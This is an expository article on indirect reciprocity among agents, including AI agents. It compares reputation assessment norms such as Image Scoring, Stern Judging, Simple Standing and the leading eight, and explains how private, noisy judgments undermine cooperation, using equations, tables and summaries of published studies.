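# Which reputation norms keep cooperation among AI agents stable when judgments are private and noisy

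## Reputation and the rules for judging others

Indirect reciprocity is a form of cooperation in which an agent helps others because third parties will learn of it and help that agent in turn. In direct reciprocity, the same two agents meet repeatedly and repay each other's favours. *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity* (Sigmund, 2012) summarises the indirect form as "You scratch my back, and someone will scratch yours." Biologists and economists developed the theory to explain why people help strangers. AI agents (programs that trade, negotiate or hand tasks to one another on behalf of their users) face the same problem, because each may deal with thousands of counterparts and meet few of them twice. Reputation can make cooperation worthwhile in these conditions, provided that the right acts earn a good name, but identifying those acts is harder than it looks.

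### The donation game

Most of the theory uses a single model, the donation game. In each round, two agents are picked at random from a large population, one as the donor and the other as the recipient. The donor may help, which lowers its own payoff by c and raises the recipient's by a larger amount b. If the donor refuses, neither payoff changes.

Suppose helping takes c = 1 from the donor and gives b = 3 to the recipient, and each agent acts once as donor and once as recipient. If everyone helps, each agent ends with 2. If nobody helps, each ends with 0. An agent that refuses while everyone else helps ends with 3, and one that helps while everyone else refuses ends with −1. Refusing leaves an agent 1 better off whatever the others do, so with no further consequences, nobody helps and everyone misses a gain of 2.

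An observer watches a donor and labels it good or bad, and later donors look at that label before deciding whether to help that donor. The assessment rule (or norm) determines which label the observer gives. The action rule determines what a donor does, given the labels it sees. A discriminator's action rule is to help recipients labeled good and refuse those labeled bad. Unconditional cooperators (ALLC) always help, and unconditional defectors (ALLD) never do.

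Assessment rules differ in how much the observer needs to know. A first-order rule depends only on whether the donor helped. A second-order rule also depends on the recipient's reputation, and a third-order rule adds the donor's reputation before acting. With two reputation labels and two actions, a third-order rule must cover eight situations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Sigmund counts 16 action rules that can be paired with them, which makes 4,096 combinations, most of them nonsensical.

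### Four ways to judge a donor

Four rules dominate the literature. The verdicts below follow the definitions in *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (2024).

| Assessment rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple Standing | good | bad | good | good |
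| Stern Judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

*The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (2016) points out that all four rules count helping a good recipient as good and refusing one as bad. They differ only in how they judge donors who meet a recipient with a bad reputation. Image Scoring, the only first-order rule of the four, judges these donors the same way as any others. Simple Standing judges them good whether they help or refuse, Shunning judges them bad either way, and Stern Judging judges them good only if they refuse. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) named this last rule in *Stern-Judging* and attributed its strength to its lack of ambiguity, since every encounter offers one good move and one bad one, and any agent can regain a good reputation in a single move.

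Second-order rules require more information, because an observer must also know the recipient's reputation when the donor acted. Evidence is mixed on whether people use that information. In *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (Tateishi and Imada, 2026), 604 participants rated donors in 16 scenarios and gave lower ratings to those who refused to help a good recipient than to those who refused to help a bad one. Several earlier experiments reviewed in the paper found that people considered mostly or only whether the donor had helped.

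### Why Image Scoring breaks down when donors err

Image Scoring is the simplest of the four rules to apply, and it works as long as nobody makes a mistake. Suppose that everyone in a population is a discriminator with a good reputation, and that one of them, Ann, intends to help a good recipient but fails. Observers see a refusal and label her bad. Bob, who is Ann's next donor, follows his action rule and refuses to help her. Observers then label Bob bad too, although he did what a discriminator should. When Carol meets Bob, she refuses to help him and loses her good reputation as well.

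Ann can repair her reputation by helping a good recipient the next time she is a donor. But an agent is a recipient about as often as it is a donor, so on average one other donor refuses Ann before then and loses its own good reputation. Each bad reputation therefore leads to about one more before it is repaired, and new mistakes add to the total.

Sigmund expresses this in one equation. Let h be the share of agents with a good name and ε the chance that intended help fails. A discriminator has a good name after acting as donor only if the recipient had a good name and the help succeeded, so the new share is (1 − ε)h. With each round, the share falls toward zero. If help fails one time in twenty, fewer than half of the agents have a good name after each has acted 14 times.

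The incentives also work against discriminators. A discriminator that refuses a bad recipient avoids the payoff loss from helping but loses its good reputation and the help that reputation would have brought. An unconditional cooperator does not lose its reputation this way. *The evolution of cooperation and diversity by integrated indirect reciprocity* (2023) describes how this chain of refusals and falling reputations removes the advantage of discriminating over helping everyone. Nothing then keeps discriminators common, and once they are rare, unconditional defectors can exploit the cooperators. In Sigmund's model, cooperation can last for a while, but random shocks eventually lead everyone to refuse help.

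The economist Robert Sugden had already described a remedy in 1986. Under his rule, which he called standing, a refusal counts against the donor only if the recipient was in good standing. In the story above, Bob would keep his good name and the chain would end with Ann. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, compared Image Scoring and standing mathematically. They found that when agents make errors, indirect reciprocity cannot be based on Image Scoring, but cooperation based on standing is evolutionarily stable.

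### The leading eight

A rule is evolutionarily stable when a few agents who behave differently do worse than those who follow it. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) let the deviants change only their action rule, reasoning that a few dissenters cannot alter an opinion that the whole population shares. Stability in this sense therefore does not protect an assessment rule against a rival assessment rule. It also does not imply cooperation, because universal refusal to help is stable under every assessment rule when nobody rewards a good reputation. The goal is to find rules that are stable and also keep agents helping.

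Two kinds of error make that search difficult. In an action error, the donor does the opposite of what it intended. Most models include only failed attempts to help and assume that a donor who intends to refuse always does. In an assessment error, the observer records the opposite of the verdict its rule prescribes.

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa went through all the third-order rules with both errors present. Exactly eight of them, each paired with a suitable action rule, kept cooperation both high and stable. Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2006), in *The leading eight*, traced the success of these rules to being nice, retaliatory, apologetic and forgiving. Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*, restate the shared properties as four principles:

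- Good donors help good recipients, and stay good by doing so.
- A donor that refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
- A good donor refuses bad recipients, and keeps its good name.
- A bad donor helps good recipients, and becomes good again.

Image Scoring and Shunning violate the third principle. Murase and Hilbe explain why good donors must refuse to help bad agents. When nearly everyone is good, almost every donor that a bad agent meets will be good. If those donors helped it anyway, a bad reputation would do it no harm, and agents would have no reason to avoid one.

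These principles fix five of the eight verdicts in a third-order rule. The other three cover a good donor that helps a bad recipient, a bad donor that helps a bad recipient, and a bad donor that refuses to help a bad recipient. Each of these three verdicts can be either good or bad, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules.

| Rule | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient |
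|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (Standing) | good | good | bad |
| L2 (Consistent Standing) | bad | good | bad |
| L3 (Simple Standing) | good | good | good |
| L4 | good | bad | good |
| L5 | bad | good | good |
| L6 (Stern Judging) | bad | bad | good |
| L7 (Staying) | good | bad | bad |
| L8 (Judging) | bad | bad | bad |

Of the eight norms, only Simple Standing and Stern Judging do not require the donor's previous reputation. In six of the eight, the matching action rule is to help good recipients and refuse bad ones. Under L1 and L2, a bad donor also helps bad recipients, because helping them restores the donor's good reputation and refusing does not.

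The count of eight rules applies to encounters between two agents. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) analyzes group interactions in a similar way and again finds five fixed verdicts, but it finds seven free ones, which gives 128 rules.

### The benchmark: one opinion shared by all

All of these results assume public assessment, in which the population holds a single opinion of each agent. Pacheco and colleagues describe how this could happen. One witness judges each donor, occasionally makes a mistake, and passes the verdict to everyone else without further distortion, so everyone shares the same mistakes. In this setting, when errors are rare, each of the leading eight brings cooperation close to 100% and is stable whenever b exceeds c.

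For larger errors Glynatsi and colleagues derived the exact conditions. Their argument weighs the cost of helping against what it does for the donor's name. Helping is the better choice if

(chance of a good name after helping − chance after refusing) × (value of a good name) > c.

For discriminators under a second-order rule, a good reputation is worth b, the benefit of being helped once. An agent keeps its reputation until it next acts as donor. Since it is equally likely to be donor or recipient, it will be a recipient once on average before then, and a good reputation will get it help that a bad one would not.

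Errors narrow the gap between the two chances. Write μ for the probability of an assessment error, μₑ for the probability that intended help fails, and ε now for the probability that a refusal looks like help to the observer. Simple Standing and Stern Judging are then evolutionarily stable exactly when

b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)(1 − ε)].

With μ and μₑ at 1% and no misperception, b/c has to exceed only 1.03. With all three errors at 10%, the threshold is 1.54. In the example with b/c = 3 and only assessment errors, the rules remain stable until observers get one verdict in three wrong. This wide margin explains why the leading eight were long the accepted answer to which rules work.

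By the same inequality, discrimination is stable only if helping benefits the donor when the recipient is good and does not when the recipient is bad. Image Scoring can never meet both conditions, because the observer ignores the recipient and helping therefore affects the donor's reputation the same way in either case. Shunning can meet both, with the same threshold as Stern Judging, but it sustains little cooperation because a donor that draws a bad recipient has no way to keep its good standing. With both μ and μₑ at 1%, the equations of Glynatsi and colleagues give 98% of agents in good standing under Simple Standing or Stern Judging and about 34% under Shunning. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2021) reports a consistent ranking from earlier work, in which Stern Judging comes first, Simple Standing is close behind, and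 Shunning and Image Scoring generally cannot raise cooperation above 50%.

Part of the case for Stern Judging comes from simulations. Pacheco and colleagues let 64 tribes of 64 agents compete, each tribe under its own third-order rule, and had the losers of conflicts shift towards the winners' rule. Across 500 runs for each value of b, Stern Judging won. The exact conditions complicate that result, because Simple Standing tolerates just as much error under them. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in how much deviants lose. They averaged over all 15 alternative action rules and found a bigger payoff gap between followers and deviants under Stern Judging. For example, an unconditional cooperator wastes the cost of helping bad recipients under both rules, but under Stern Judging it also loses its good reputation.

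L7, also called Staying, is the rule most tolerant of error. Under it, a bad donor that meets a bad recipient remains bad whatever it does. Bad reputations therefore last longer, which makes a good one more valuable, so agents will tolerate more noise to keep it. Murase and Hilbe find the same trade-off across a wider family of rules, where those that correct mistakes quickly need a higher benefit of cooperation to be stable.

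Agents that learn from experience reach similar results. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), all eight strategies are stable when reputations are always visible and the agents' discount factor, the weight they give to the next round's payoff relative to the present one, exceeds c/b, or one third when b/c = 3. Learners in the paper also cooperate under Image Scoring, but in that simulation they always refuse bad recipients and learn only how to treat good ones. The simulation therefore leaves out the choice that makes Image Scoring fail, which is whether to help a bad recipient.

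### From one opinion to a table of opinions

Glynatsi and colleagues themselves call public assessment a strong idealization. If every agent judges for itself, describing the population requires an image matrix, a table that records "who is good in the eyes of whom" (Uchida and Sasaki, 2013). Each row holds one agent's opinions, and each column holds the opinions that others have of one agent. For a thousand agents, the matrix has a million entries. Under public assessment all the rows are identical, so one row of a thousand labels is enough.

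Sigmund describes how the table changes under a second-order rule. The donor, agent j, looks up the recipient, agent k, in its own row and helps or refuses accordingly. Every agent i that sees this looks up k in row i, applies the assessment rule and overwrites its entry for j. Agents that did not see the encounter leave their entries unchanged. Because each observer judges the donor using the observer's own row, the guarantees proved for public assessment no longer hold once the rows differ. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) examines this problem for the leading eight.

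## How one mistaken judgment spreads when judgments are private

Suppose every agent follows Stern Judging and thinks well of all the others. Finn helps a good recipient while Dana and Eli watch. Dana records Finn as good, but Eli makes an assessment error and records him as bad.

The next donor to meet Finn thinks well of him and helps. Under Stern Judging, helping is good only if the recipient is good, so Dana forms a good opinion of this donor and Eli forms a bad one. Eli has applied the rule correctly, and he disagrees with Dana only because they have different opinions of Finn. If somebody later helps that donor, Dana and Eli will disagree about the new helper as well.

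Eli's own reputation is also at risk. If he is the donor when he meets Finn, his action rule requires him to refuse help, and everyone who thinks well of Finn sees Eli refuse a good agent. They record Eli as bad and then refuse to help him. *We both think you did wrong* (2023) describes how a single disagreement can spread through a population, with no further errors, until all opinions are bad or essentially random.

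### Acts that settle a disagreement and acts that pass it on

Dana and Eli stop disagreeing about Finn once he acts as donor towards someone they agree about, because both then judge him afresh with the same opinion of the recipient. Finn will be a recipient about once before he next acts as donor, so the disagreement has about one chance to spread to someone else. Whether it spreads depends on the assessment rule and on what Finn's donor does. The table shows the verdicts of two observers who disagree about the recipient and make no new errors.

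| Assessment rule | Donor helps | Donor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | both judge the donor good | both judge the donor bad |
| Simple Standing | both judge the donor good | they disagree |
| Stern Judging | they disagree | they disagree |
| Shunning | they disagree | both judge the donor bad |

Under Stern Judging, each disagreement therefore leads to about one more before it ends, so disagreements accumulate as bad reputations do under Image Scoring. Under Simple Standing, only refusals pass a disagreement on, and refusals are rare while most agents think well of each other. Under Shunning, helping passes a disagreement on, and a refusal ends it by giving the donor a bad reputation with both observers.

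### The long-run share of good opinions

The damage is easiest to calculate in an extreme case that Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, call solitary observation. One randomly chosen agent watches each act, and nobody else learns of it. Because no two agents judge the same act, their opinions are statistically independent.

Let h be the share of good opinions in the image matrix. Donors help exactly those they think good, so h is also the rate of cooperation. Donor and observer each think well of the recipient with probability h, which gives four cases:

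- With probability h², both think the recipient good, and the observer sees a donor help a good recipient.
- With probability h(1 − h), only the donor thinks the recipient good, and the observer sees help for a bad recipient.
- With probability h(1 − h), only the observer thinks the recipient good, and sees a donor refuse a good recipient.
- With probability (1 − h)², both think the recipient bad, and the observer sees a donor refuse a bad recipient.

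In each case, the observer records a good opinion with probability 1 − μ if the rule prescribes "good" and with probability μ if it prescribes "bad", where μ is the chance of an assessment error. In the long run, the share of good opinions is the same among new verdicts as among old ones, so adding up the four cases gives an equation for h.

Under Simple Standing, only refusing a good recipient is bad, so

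h = (1 − μ)[1 − h(1 − h)] + μh(1 − h).

With μ = 0.02, this becomes 0.96h² − 1.96h + 0.98 = 0. The solutions are 0.875 and about 1.17. A share cannot exceed 1, so h is 0.875.

Under Stern Judging, the donor earns a good verdict when donor and observer hold the same opinion of the recipient, so

h = (1 − μ)[h² + (1 − h)²] + 2μh(1 − h).

With μ = 0.02 this becomes 1.92h² − 2.92h + 0.98 = 0, with solutions 0.5 and about 1.02. Only 0.5 is possible.

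The same method gives h = μ + (1 − 2μ)h² for Shunning, and h = (1 − μ)h + μ(1 − h) for Image Scoring. Comparing these results with public assessment at the same error rate shows how much of the damage comes from disagreement. Under public assessment, the donor and observer always agree, so only the first and last of the four cases can occur.

| Assessment rule | Good opinions, public assessment | Good opinions, private assessment with one observer |
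|---|---|---|
| Simple Standing | 98% | 87.5% |
| Stern Judging | 98% | 50% |
| Image Scoring | 50% | 50% |
| Shunning | 50% | 2% |

Disagreement lowers cooperation by about 10 percentage points under Simple Standing and by about 48 under each of the other two second-order rules. It has no effect under Image Scoring. *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (2024) points out that this rule ignores the recipient's reputation, so reputations develop identically whether assessment is public or private. Cooperation under Image Scoring settles at one half here, rather than at zero as it did when failed help was the only error, because assessment errors also turn bad verdicts into good ones.

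Simple Standing does well in this comparison, but small errors still have a large effect. Solving its equation for any μ gives

h = [(1 − μ) − √(μ(1 − μ))] / (1 − 2μ),

so the share of bad opinions shrinks roughly with the square root of the error rate. Cutting errors twentyfold, from 2% to 0.1%, reduces bad opinions only fourfold, from 12.5% to about 3%. Solitary observation is the worst case for this rule, however. If everyone watches every act and errs independently, Simple Standing keeps about 96% good opinions at 2% error, according to an approximation that Murase and Hilbe take from the work of Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*.

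### Stern Judging at any error rate

More observers do not rescue Stern Judging, and neither do more careful ones. For solitary observation, the equation for h factorises into

(2h − 1)[(1 − 2μ)h − (1 − μ)] = 0.

One solution is h = 1/2, whatever the error rate μ. The other is h = (1 − μ)/(1 − 2μ), which exceeds 1 whenever μ is positive. It equals 1 and allows full cooperation only when μ = 0.

When everyone watches every act, opinions are no longer independent, but counting disagreements leads to the same answer. Let d be the chance that two observers disagree about a randomly chosen agent. Under Stern Judging, they disagree about the donor if they disagreed about the recipient, unless exactly one of them makes an error, which reverses the outcome. The chance of exactly one error is x = 2μ(1 − μ), so after the donor acts

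new d = d(1 − x) + (1 − d)x.

This has a single equilibrium, d = 1/2, for any x between 0 and 1. Two agents then agree about a third agent only half the time. An observer judges a donor good only when the two agree about the recipient, so half of all opinions are also good.

A low error rate delays this outcome but doesn't change it. At 1% error, two observers disagree about 43% of agents after each agent has acted 50 times. Uchida and Sasaki (2013) found a similar pattern in a simulation reported in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*. They started 100 agents with good opinions of everyone, set the assessment error at 1% and let each agent observe 99% of acts. Nearly everyone still agreed about each agent after 50 acts in total, but after 5,000 acts, or 50 per agent, the matrix of agents' opinions of one another was disordered.

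### Missed observations

Uchida and Sasaki also prove that Stern Judging falls to one half even without assessment errors if some agents miss some acts and donors occasionally fail to help. Suppose Finn intends to help a good recipient but fails. Dana sees this and records him as bad. Eli doesn't see it and keeps his good opinion of Finn. Dana and Eli now disagree about Finn, just as they would if one of them had misjudged him.

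Missing information does much less harm when agents share their opinions. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) shows that under public assessment, unseen acts change neither the level of cooperation nor the conditions for its stability. If observers see only half of all acts, a donor's choice is half as likely to affect its reputation, but the resulting reputation lasts twice as long and so matters twice as much, which exactly cancels the first effect.

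Cooperation is harder to sustain if donors sometimes cannot find out the recipient's reputation. *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2011) studied donors that help good and unknown recipients but refuse bad ones. When donor and observer either both know the recipient's reputation or both lack it, the chance of knowing it must exceed c/b, which is one in three when b/c = 3. Agents can therefore cooperate despite large gaps in their knowledge if they all have the same gaps, but under private assessment the gaps differ from agent to agent.

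### How a population splits into hostile camps

An average of one half can reflect either scattered disagreement or two organised camps. Oishi, Shimada and Ito (2012), in *Group Formation through Indirect Reciprocity*, proved that Stern Judging can produce camps even when no one makes errors. In their model everyone sees every act, but agents begin with random opinions of one another, each good with probability p.

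Under Stern Judging, each time a donor acts, the population's opinions about the donor become either the same as its opinions about the recipient or the exact opposite. Eventually, opinions about every agent follow one pattern or its reverse. Agents who began with the same opinion of one particular agent end up agreeing about everyone, while the rest hold the opposite opinion of everyone. A donor always acts on its own opinion, so its camp approves of what it does and the other camp disapproves. The population splits into two groups, in the proportion p to 1 − p, and agents help only members of their own group.

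Oishi and colleagues examined all 16 second-order rules and found that only Stern Judging splits agents into groups like these. Under 12 of the rules, at least one of the donor's two possible acts gets the same judgment from every observer, and over time such acts bring the whole population into agreement.

The split also weakens the incentive to cooperate, because an unconditional defector that offends one camp pleases the other. Discrimination is evolutionarily stable in this model only if

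b/c > ½[1/(2p − 1)² + 1].

With camps of 90% and 10%, the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) must exceed about 1.3. With camps of 60% and 40%, it must exceed 13, and with equal camps no benefit is large enough.

Errors then move agents between camps. *Indirect reciprocity as a dynamics for weak balance* (Bae, Shimada and Baek, 2025) traces the steps under Judging (L8), the strictest of the leading eight. If an agent mistakes a member of the opposing camp for good and helps it, the opposing camp approves and begins to help the agent. The agent's old friends see it helping an enemy and stop helping it, so the agent changes sides. If an agent instead mistakes a friend for bad, the friendship may recover, or the agent may end up alone, which has a probability of 1/m in a camp of m agents.

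Under Stern Judging, a population can split into at most two hostile groups, because any donor that refuses to help a bad recipient is judged good. Under Judging, a bad donor that refuses a bad recipient stays bad, so the population can split into many mutually hostile groups, typically one large and several small. Bae and colleagues also found that changing one judgment in either norm can reunite the population. If a good donor stays good after helping a bad recipient, Judging becomes Staying (L7), Stern Judging becomes L4, and large populations merge into a single friendly group under either new norm.

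These camps need time to form, and Bae and colleagues assume that errors are rare enough for opinions to settle before the next one. When errors are frequent, the camps break down into the disorder that Uchida and Sasaki observed.

### The leading eight under private assessment

A rule must maintain good opinions among cooperators and also compete successfully with ALLC and ALLD. Hilbe and colleagues tested each of the leading eight in a population of 50 whose members could follow that rule or either of these two strategies. The benefit of help was five times its cost. The donor and recipient always learned what the donor did, and every other agent learned it with probability 90%. Anyone who learned of an act misread it 5% of the time, mistaking help for refusal or vice versa. Agents tended to copy others with higher payoffs and rarely switched strategy at random.

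The first three columns of figures below show what share of the rule's followers' opinions about each type were good, in a fixed population with 30 agents of each type. The last column shows how common the rule was, on average, once agents could change strategy.

| Rule | Good opinions of own kind | Good opinions of ALLC | Good opinions of ALLD | Average share of agents following the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
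| L1 (Standing) | 88.4% | 96.7% | 7.5% | 30.0% |
| L2 (Consistent Standing) | 56.8% | 63.0% | 10.1% | 89.1% |
| L3 (Simple Standing) | 89.8% | 96.4% | 30.8% | 0.5% |
| L4 | 87.4% | 95.1% | 30.9% | 0.1% |
| L5 | 65.4% | 70.1% | 42.3% | 0.5% |
| L6 (Stern Judging) | 50.0% | 50.5% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| L7 (Staying) | 86.4% | 95.0% | 5.0% | 24.4% |
| L8 (Judging) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |

Five of the eight rules sustained almost no cooperation. Half the agents followed L8, but they thought everyone bad and refused to help anyone, so they did the same as unconditional defectors. This total collapse depends partly on the kind of error in the model. Under L8, a bad donor that meets a bad recipient stays bad whatever it does, so once all opinions are bad, misreading an act cannot produce a good one. An error that flips the judgment itself can produce one, and Bae and colleagues cite a model with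 such errors in which about 30% of opinions under L8 are good.

Simple Standing and L4 failed for a different reason. Their followers had good opinions of almost nine in ten fellow followers. But both rules, like L5 and Stern Judging, give a good reputation to a bad donor that refuses to help a bad recipient. Where defectors are common, they often meet and refuse to help one another, and so earn good reputations. Once defectors had taken over, followers of these four rules could almost never displace them.

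Consistent Standing avoids that weakness and was by far the most successful rule, but its followers thought well of only 57% of their fellow followers. With this rule available, average cooperation rarely exceeded 65%, even when Hilbe and colleagues varied the benefit, the error rate and the chance of observation. With c = 1, the rule resists unconditional defectors when b is above about 1.5 and unconditional cooperators when b is below about 5, but a variant that differs in a single verdict can invade throughout the range between those values.

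L1 and L7 each took part in a cycle in which unconditional cooperators replaced the rule's followers, defectors replaced the cooperators, and the rule's followers eventually replaced the defectors. Defectors were the hardest to displace and made up about two thirds of the population on average. As the table shows, followers of both rules thought better of unconditional cooperators than of each other, because an agent that always helps never refuses someone whom others consider good. This may be why the cooperators could invade. When agents switched to random strategies more often, in 1% to 10% of updates, cooperation was higher, and followers of L1 or L7 could coexist with unconditional cooperators for long periods.

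Schmid (2021), in *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information*, a thesis that includes the same study, examines what happens after a single error. At the start, all agents consider each other good, except that one agent mistakenly considers one other agent bad. No further errors occur. Under L1 and Simple Standing, the population always returns to full agreement, in a time proportional to its size, because an agent can regain a good reputation with everyone by helping anyone. Under Stern Judging and L8, a population of N agents fails to recover with probability 1/N. When this happens, the agent that made the error ends up considering everyone else bad, and they all consider it bad.

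For 50 agents, the chance of recovery is 98%, but recovery takes about 175 interactions on average, according to Schmid's formula. At the error and observation rates in the simulations, about two agents misread each act, so hundreds of new errors would occur before the population could recover from the first.

### Five ways to stop the spread

Researchers have proposed five main answers, each of which interrupts this process at a different point:

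- Judge leniently. If helping always earns a good name, most acts settle disagreements and few pass them on.
- Share opinions. Gossip or a common record can bring observers back into agreement, and Murase and Hilbe prove that no cooperative rule is evolutionarily stable when opinions are fully independent.
- Refine judgments. If observers keep a score or wait for several observations, one misread act need not turn a good opinion into a bad one.
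- Ignore the recipient. Observers who judge only the donor's own acts have no earlier disagreement to pass on, although they need some other remedy for the weakness of Image Scoring.
- Secure identity first. No assessment rule can hold agents to their records if they can drop a bad name or invent witnesses to their good conduct.

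## The view that lenient rules are enough

Lenient judging requires less of agents than the other four answers. Agents need no gossip, common record or finer scale of reputation. They only have to change one verdict of Stern Judging, by no longer condemning a good donor for helping a bad recipient. Murase and Hilbe note that the rules that succeed under private assessment tend to be lenient, whereas stern rules do better in models of public assessment.

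The best evidence for leniency comes from two papers by Fujimoto and Ohtsuki. One of them, *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023), tested whether each of the 16 second-order rules could resist invasion by a few followers of each of the other 15. Every agent watched every act and made its own assessment errors. Only three rules could ever resist all the others. Under one, observers call everyone bad, so nobody helps. Under Shunning, agents helped about as rarely as they made errors. Under Simple Standing, agents nearly always helped when errors were rare. Stern Judging failed at every error rate and every benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c), because half the population thought well of any given agent, even a defector.

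### Tracking how many others approve

Six of the leading eight also use the donor's previous reputation, which makes their image matrices harder to analyse. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) replaces the matrix with two facts about each agent. Its goodness is the share of other agents that think it good. Its self-reputation is whether it thinks itself good. Self-reputation matters because, under L1 and L2, a donor that thinks itself bad should help bad recipients as well as good ones.

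Suppose a donor with a goodness of 80% meets a recipient with a goodness of 90%. The donor has a 90% chance of thinking well of the recipient, and it acts on that opinion and on its self-reputation. About 72% of observers think well of both agents, 18% of only the recipient, 8% of only the donor and 2% of neither. If the donor helps, each observer applies the assessment rule to its own opinions of the two agents. Before any new errors, everyone then thinks the donor is good under Simple Standing. Under L5, 92% do, because the 8% who think well of only the donor disapprove of a good donor helping a bad recipient. Under Stern Judging, 90% do, because the 2% who think well of neither agent also disapprove.

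Fujimoto and Ohtsuki repeated this calculation over all possible pairs until the distribution of goodness stopped changing. The computing time does not grow with the population, and the results closely matched simulations of 501 agents in which 3% of actions and 10% of assessments went wrong.

### Three classes among the leading eight

The eight rules fall into three classes based on two verdicts about helping a bad recipient. The last column shows how often a rule's followers cooperate with each other when assessment errors are rare and 3% of actions go wrong.

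| Rules | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L3 (Simple Standing), L4, L7 (Staying) | good | good under L1 and L3, bad under L4 and L7 | about 97% |
| L2 (Consistent Standing), L5 | bad | good | about 80% |
| L6 (Stern Judging), L8 (Judging) | bad | bad | at most 50% |

In the top row, cooperation is as high as the action errors allow. The 80% for L2 can't be compared directly with the 57% of good opinions that Hilbe and colleagues found among L2's followers, because two thirds of their population cooperated or defected unconditionally, and errors were more common in their study.

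Dana, who thinks Finn good, and Eli, who thinks him bad, show why these two verdicts matter. Suppose Gita, whom both think good, helps Finn. Dana sees a good donor help a good recipient and approves under any of the eight rules. Eli sees a good donor help a bad recipient. Under L1, L3, L4 and L7 he also approves, so the disagreement about Finn does not spread to Gita. Under the other four rules he judges Gita bad, so he and Dana now disagree about both Finn and Gita.

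The other verdict, on a bad donor who helps a bad recipient, determines how long the new disagreement lasts. Suppose Gita next helps Hugo, whom Dana thinks good and Eli thinks bad. Eli sees a bad donor helping a bad recipient. Under L2 and L5, Eli now judges Gita good, so Eli and Dana agree about her again. Under L6 and L8, Eli still judges Gita bad, and the disagreement continues.

The lenient rules also limit the damage from refusals. Under Simple Standing with an assessment error of 1% and no failed help, an agent that has just helped someone has a goodness of 99%. Occasionally a donor misjudges its recipient and refuses to help. Nearly everyone disapproves, and the donor's goodness drops to about 2%. The next donor to meet this agent almost certainly refuses as well, but most observers think that refusal is justified, so the second donor's goodness is still about 97%. At any time, about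 98% of agents last helped someone, about 1% last refused because they misjudged a recipient, and about 1% last refused an agent that had done so. The average goodness is 98%, or 1 − 2μ for a small error rate μ, and Fujimoto and Ohtsuki derive the same average for L1, L4 and L7.

### The price of leniency

An agent that always helps does better than this because it never refuses anyone by mistake. At a 1% error rate, 99% of observers judge it to be good. The table compares it with a follower of Simple Standing and an unconditional defector when each invader is rare. The payoffs are for c = 1, with each agent acting once as donor and once as recipient.

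| Agent | Gives help | Receives help | Payoff if b = 1.5 | Payoff if b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower of Simple Standing | 98% | 98% | 0.490 | 1.96 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 100% | 99% | 0.485 | 1.97 |
| Unconditional defector | 0% | 3% | 0.045 | 0.09 |

Defectors do badly at either value of b, but unconditional cooperators do better than followers when b is 3. Compared with a follower, an unconditional cooperator gives extra help in a share 2μ of its turns as donor, losing c each time, and receives extra help in a share μ of its turns as recipient, gaining b each time. It therefore does better when μb exceeds 2μc, that is, when b/c exceeds 2. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki prove that, when assessment errors are rare and there are no action errors, all four lenient rules are stable against unconditional cooperators and defectors only when b/c lies between 1 and 2.

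The error rate cancels out of this condition, so more careful observers do not raise the limit. Raising the benefit of help makes matters worse because it makes the cooperator's slightly better reputation more valuable, while a follower still saves only c by refusing to help.

Failed attempts to help widen the range. Each failure gives the donor a bad reputation with almost everyone, and followers of the rule can later refuse to help that agent without harming their own reputations. An unconditional cooperator still helps it, which lowers the cooperator's own payoff. If intended help fails with probability μₑ, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 2 + μₑ/μ, or 3 when failures and misjudgments are equally common. The lenient rules are therefore most vulnerable where agents act reliably but judge one another poorly.

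L2 and L5 are stable over a wider range of b/c because their followers can tell unconditional cooperators from discriminators. When everyone agrees that a recipient is bad, a discriminator refuses to help and keeps its good reputation, while an unconditional cooperator helps and loses its own. Observers under the lenient rules approve of both. Approving of help to a bad recipient stops disagreements from spreading, but it also lets unconditional cooperators keep a good reputation. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki say this approval creates a trade-off between the level of cooperation and resistance to these invaders. L6 and L8 gain nothing from their strictness. Defectors can always invade L6, and they can invade L8 unless b/c exceeds roughly 5 to 10.

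### Invaders with rules of their own

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki tested the leading eight only against unconditional cooperators and defectors, so the ranges above are upper bounds on stability. For example, the L2 variant that Hilbe and colleagues found can invade L2 where neither unconditional type can.

In the paper on second-order rules, with 10% assessment errors and no failed help, Simple Standing resisted all 15 rivals when b/c was between 1.92 and 4.38. Followers of Image Scoring set the lower limit, since agents that call everyone bad could invade only below 1.42. The upper limit of 4.38 is higher than 2, but it applies to agents that mean to judge everyone good and sometimes record "bad" by mistake. They then refuse a good recipient and lose their good name, much as followers of Simple Standing do. If they are replaced in the same equations with agents that always help, whatever their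 opinion, the limit falls to about 2.2. At that error rate, Simple Standing therefore resists both Image Scoring and true unconditional cooperators only when b/c is between about 1.9 and 2.2.

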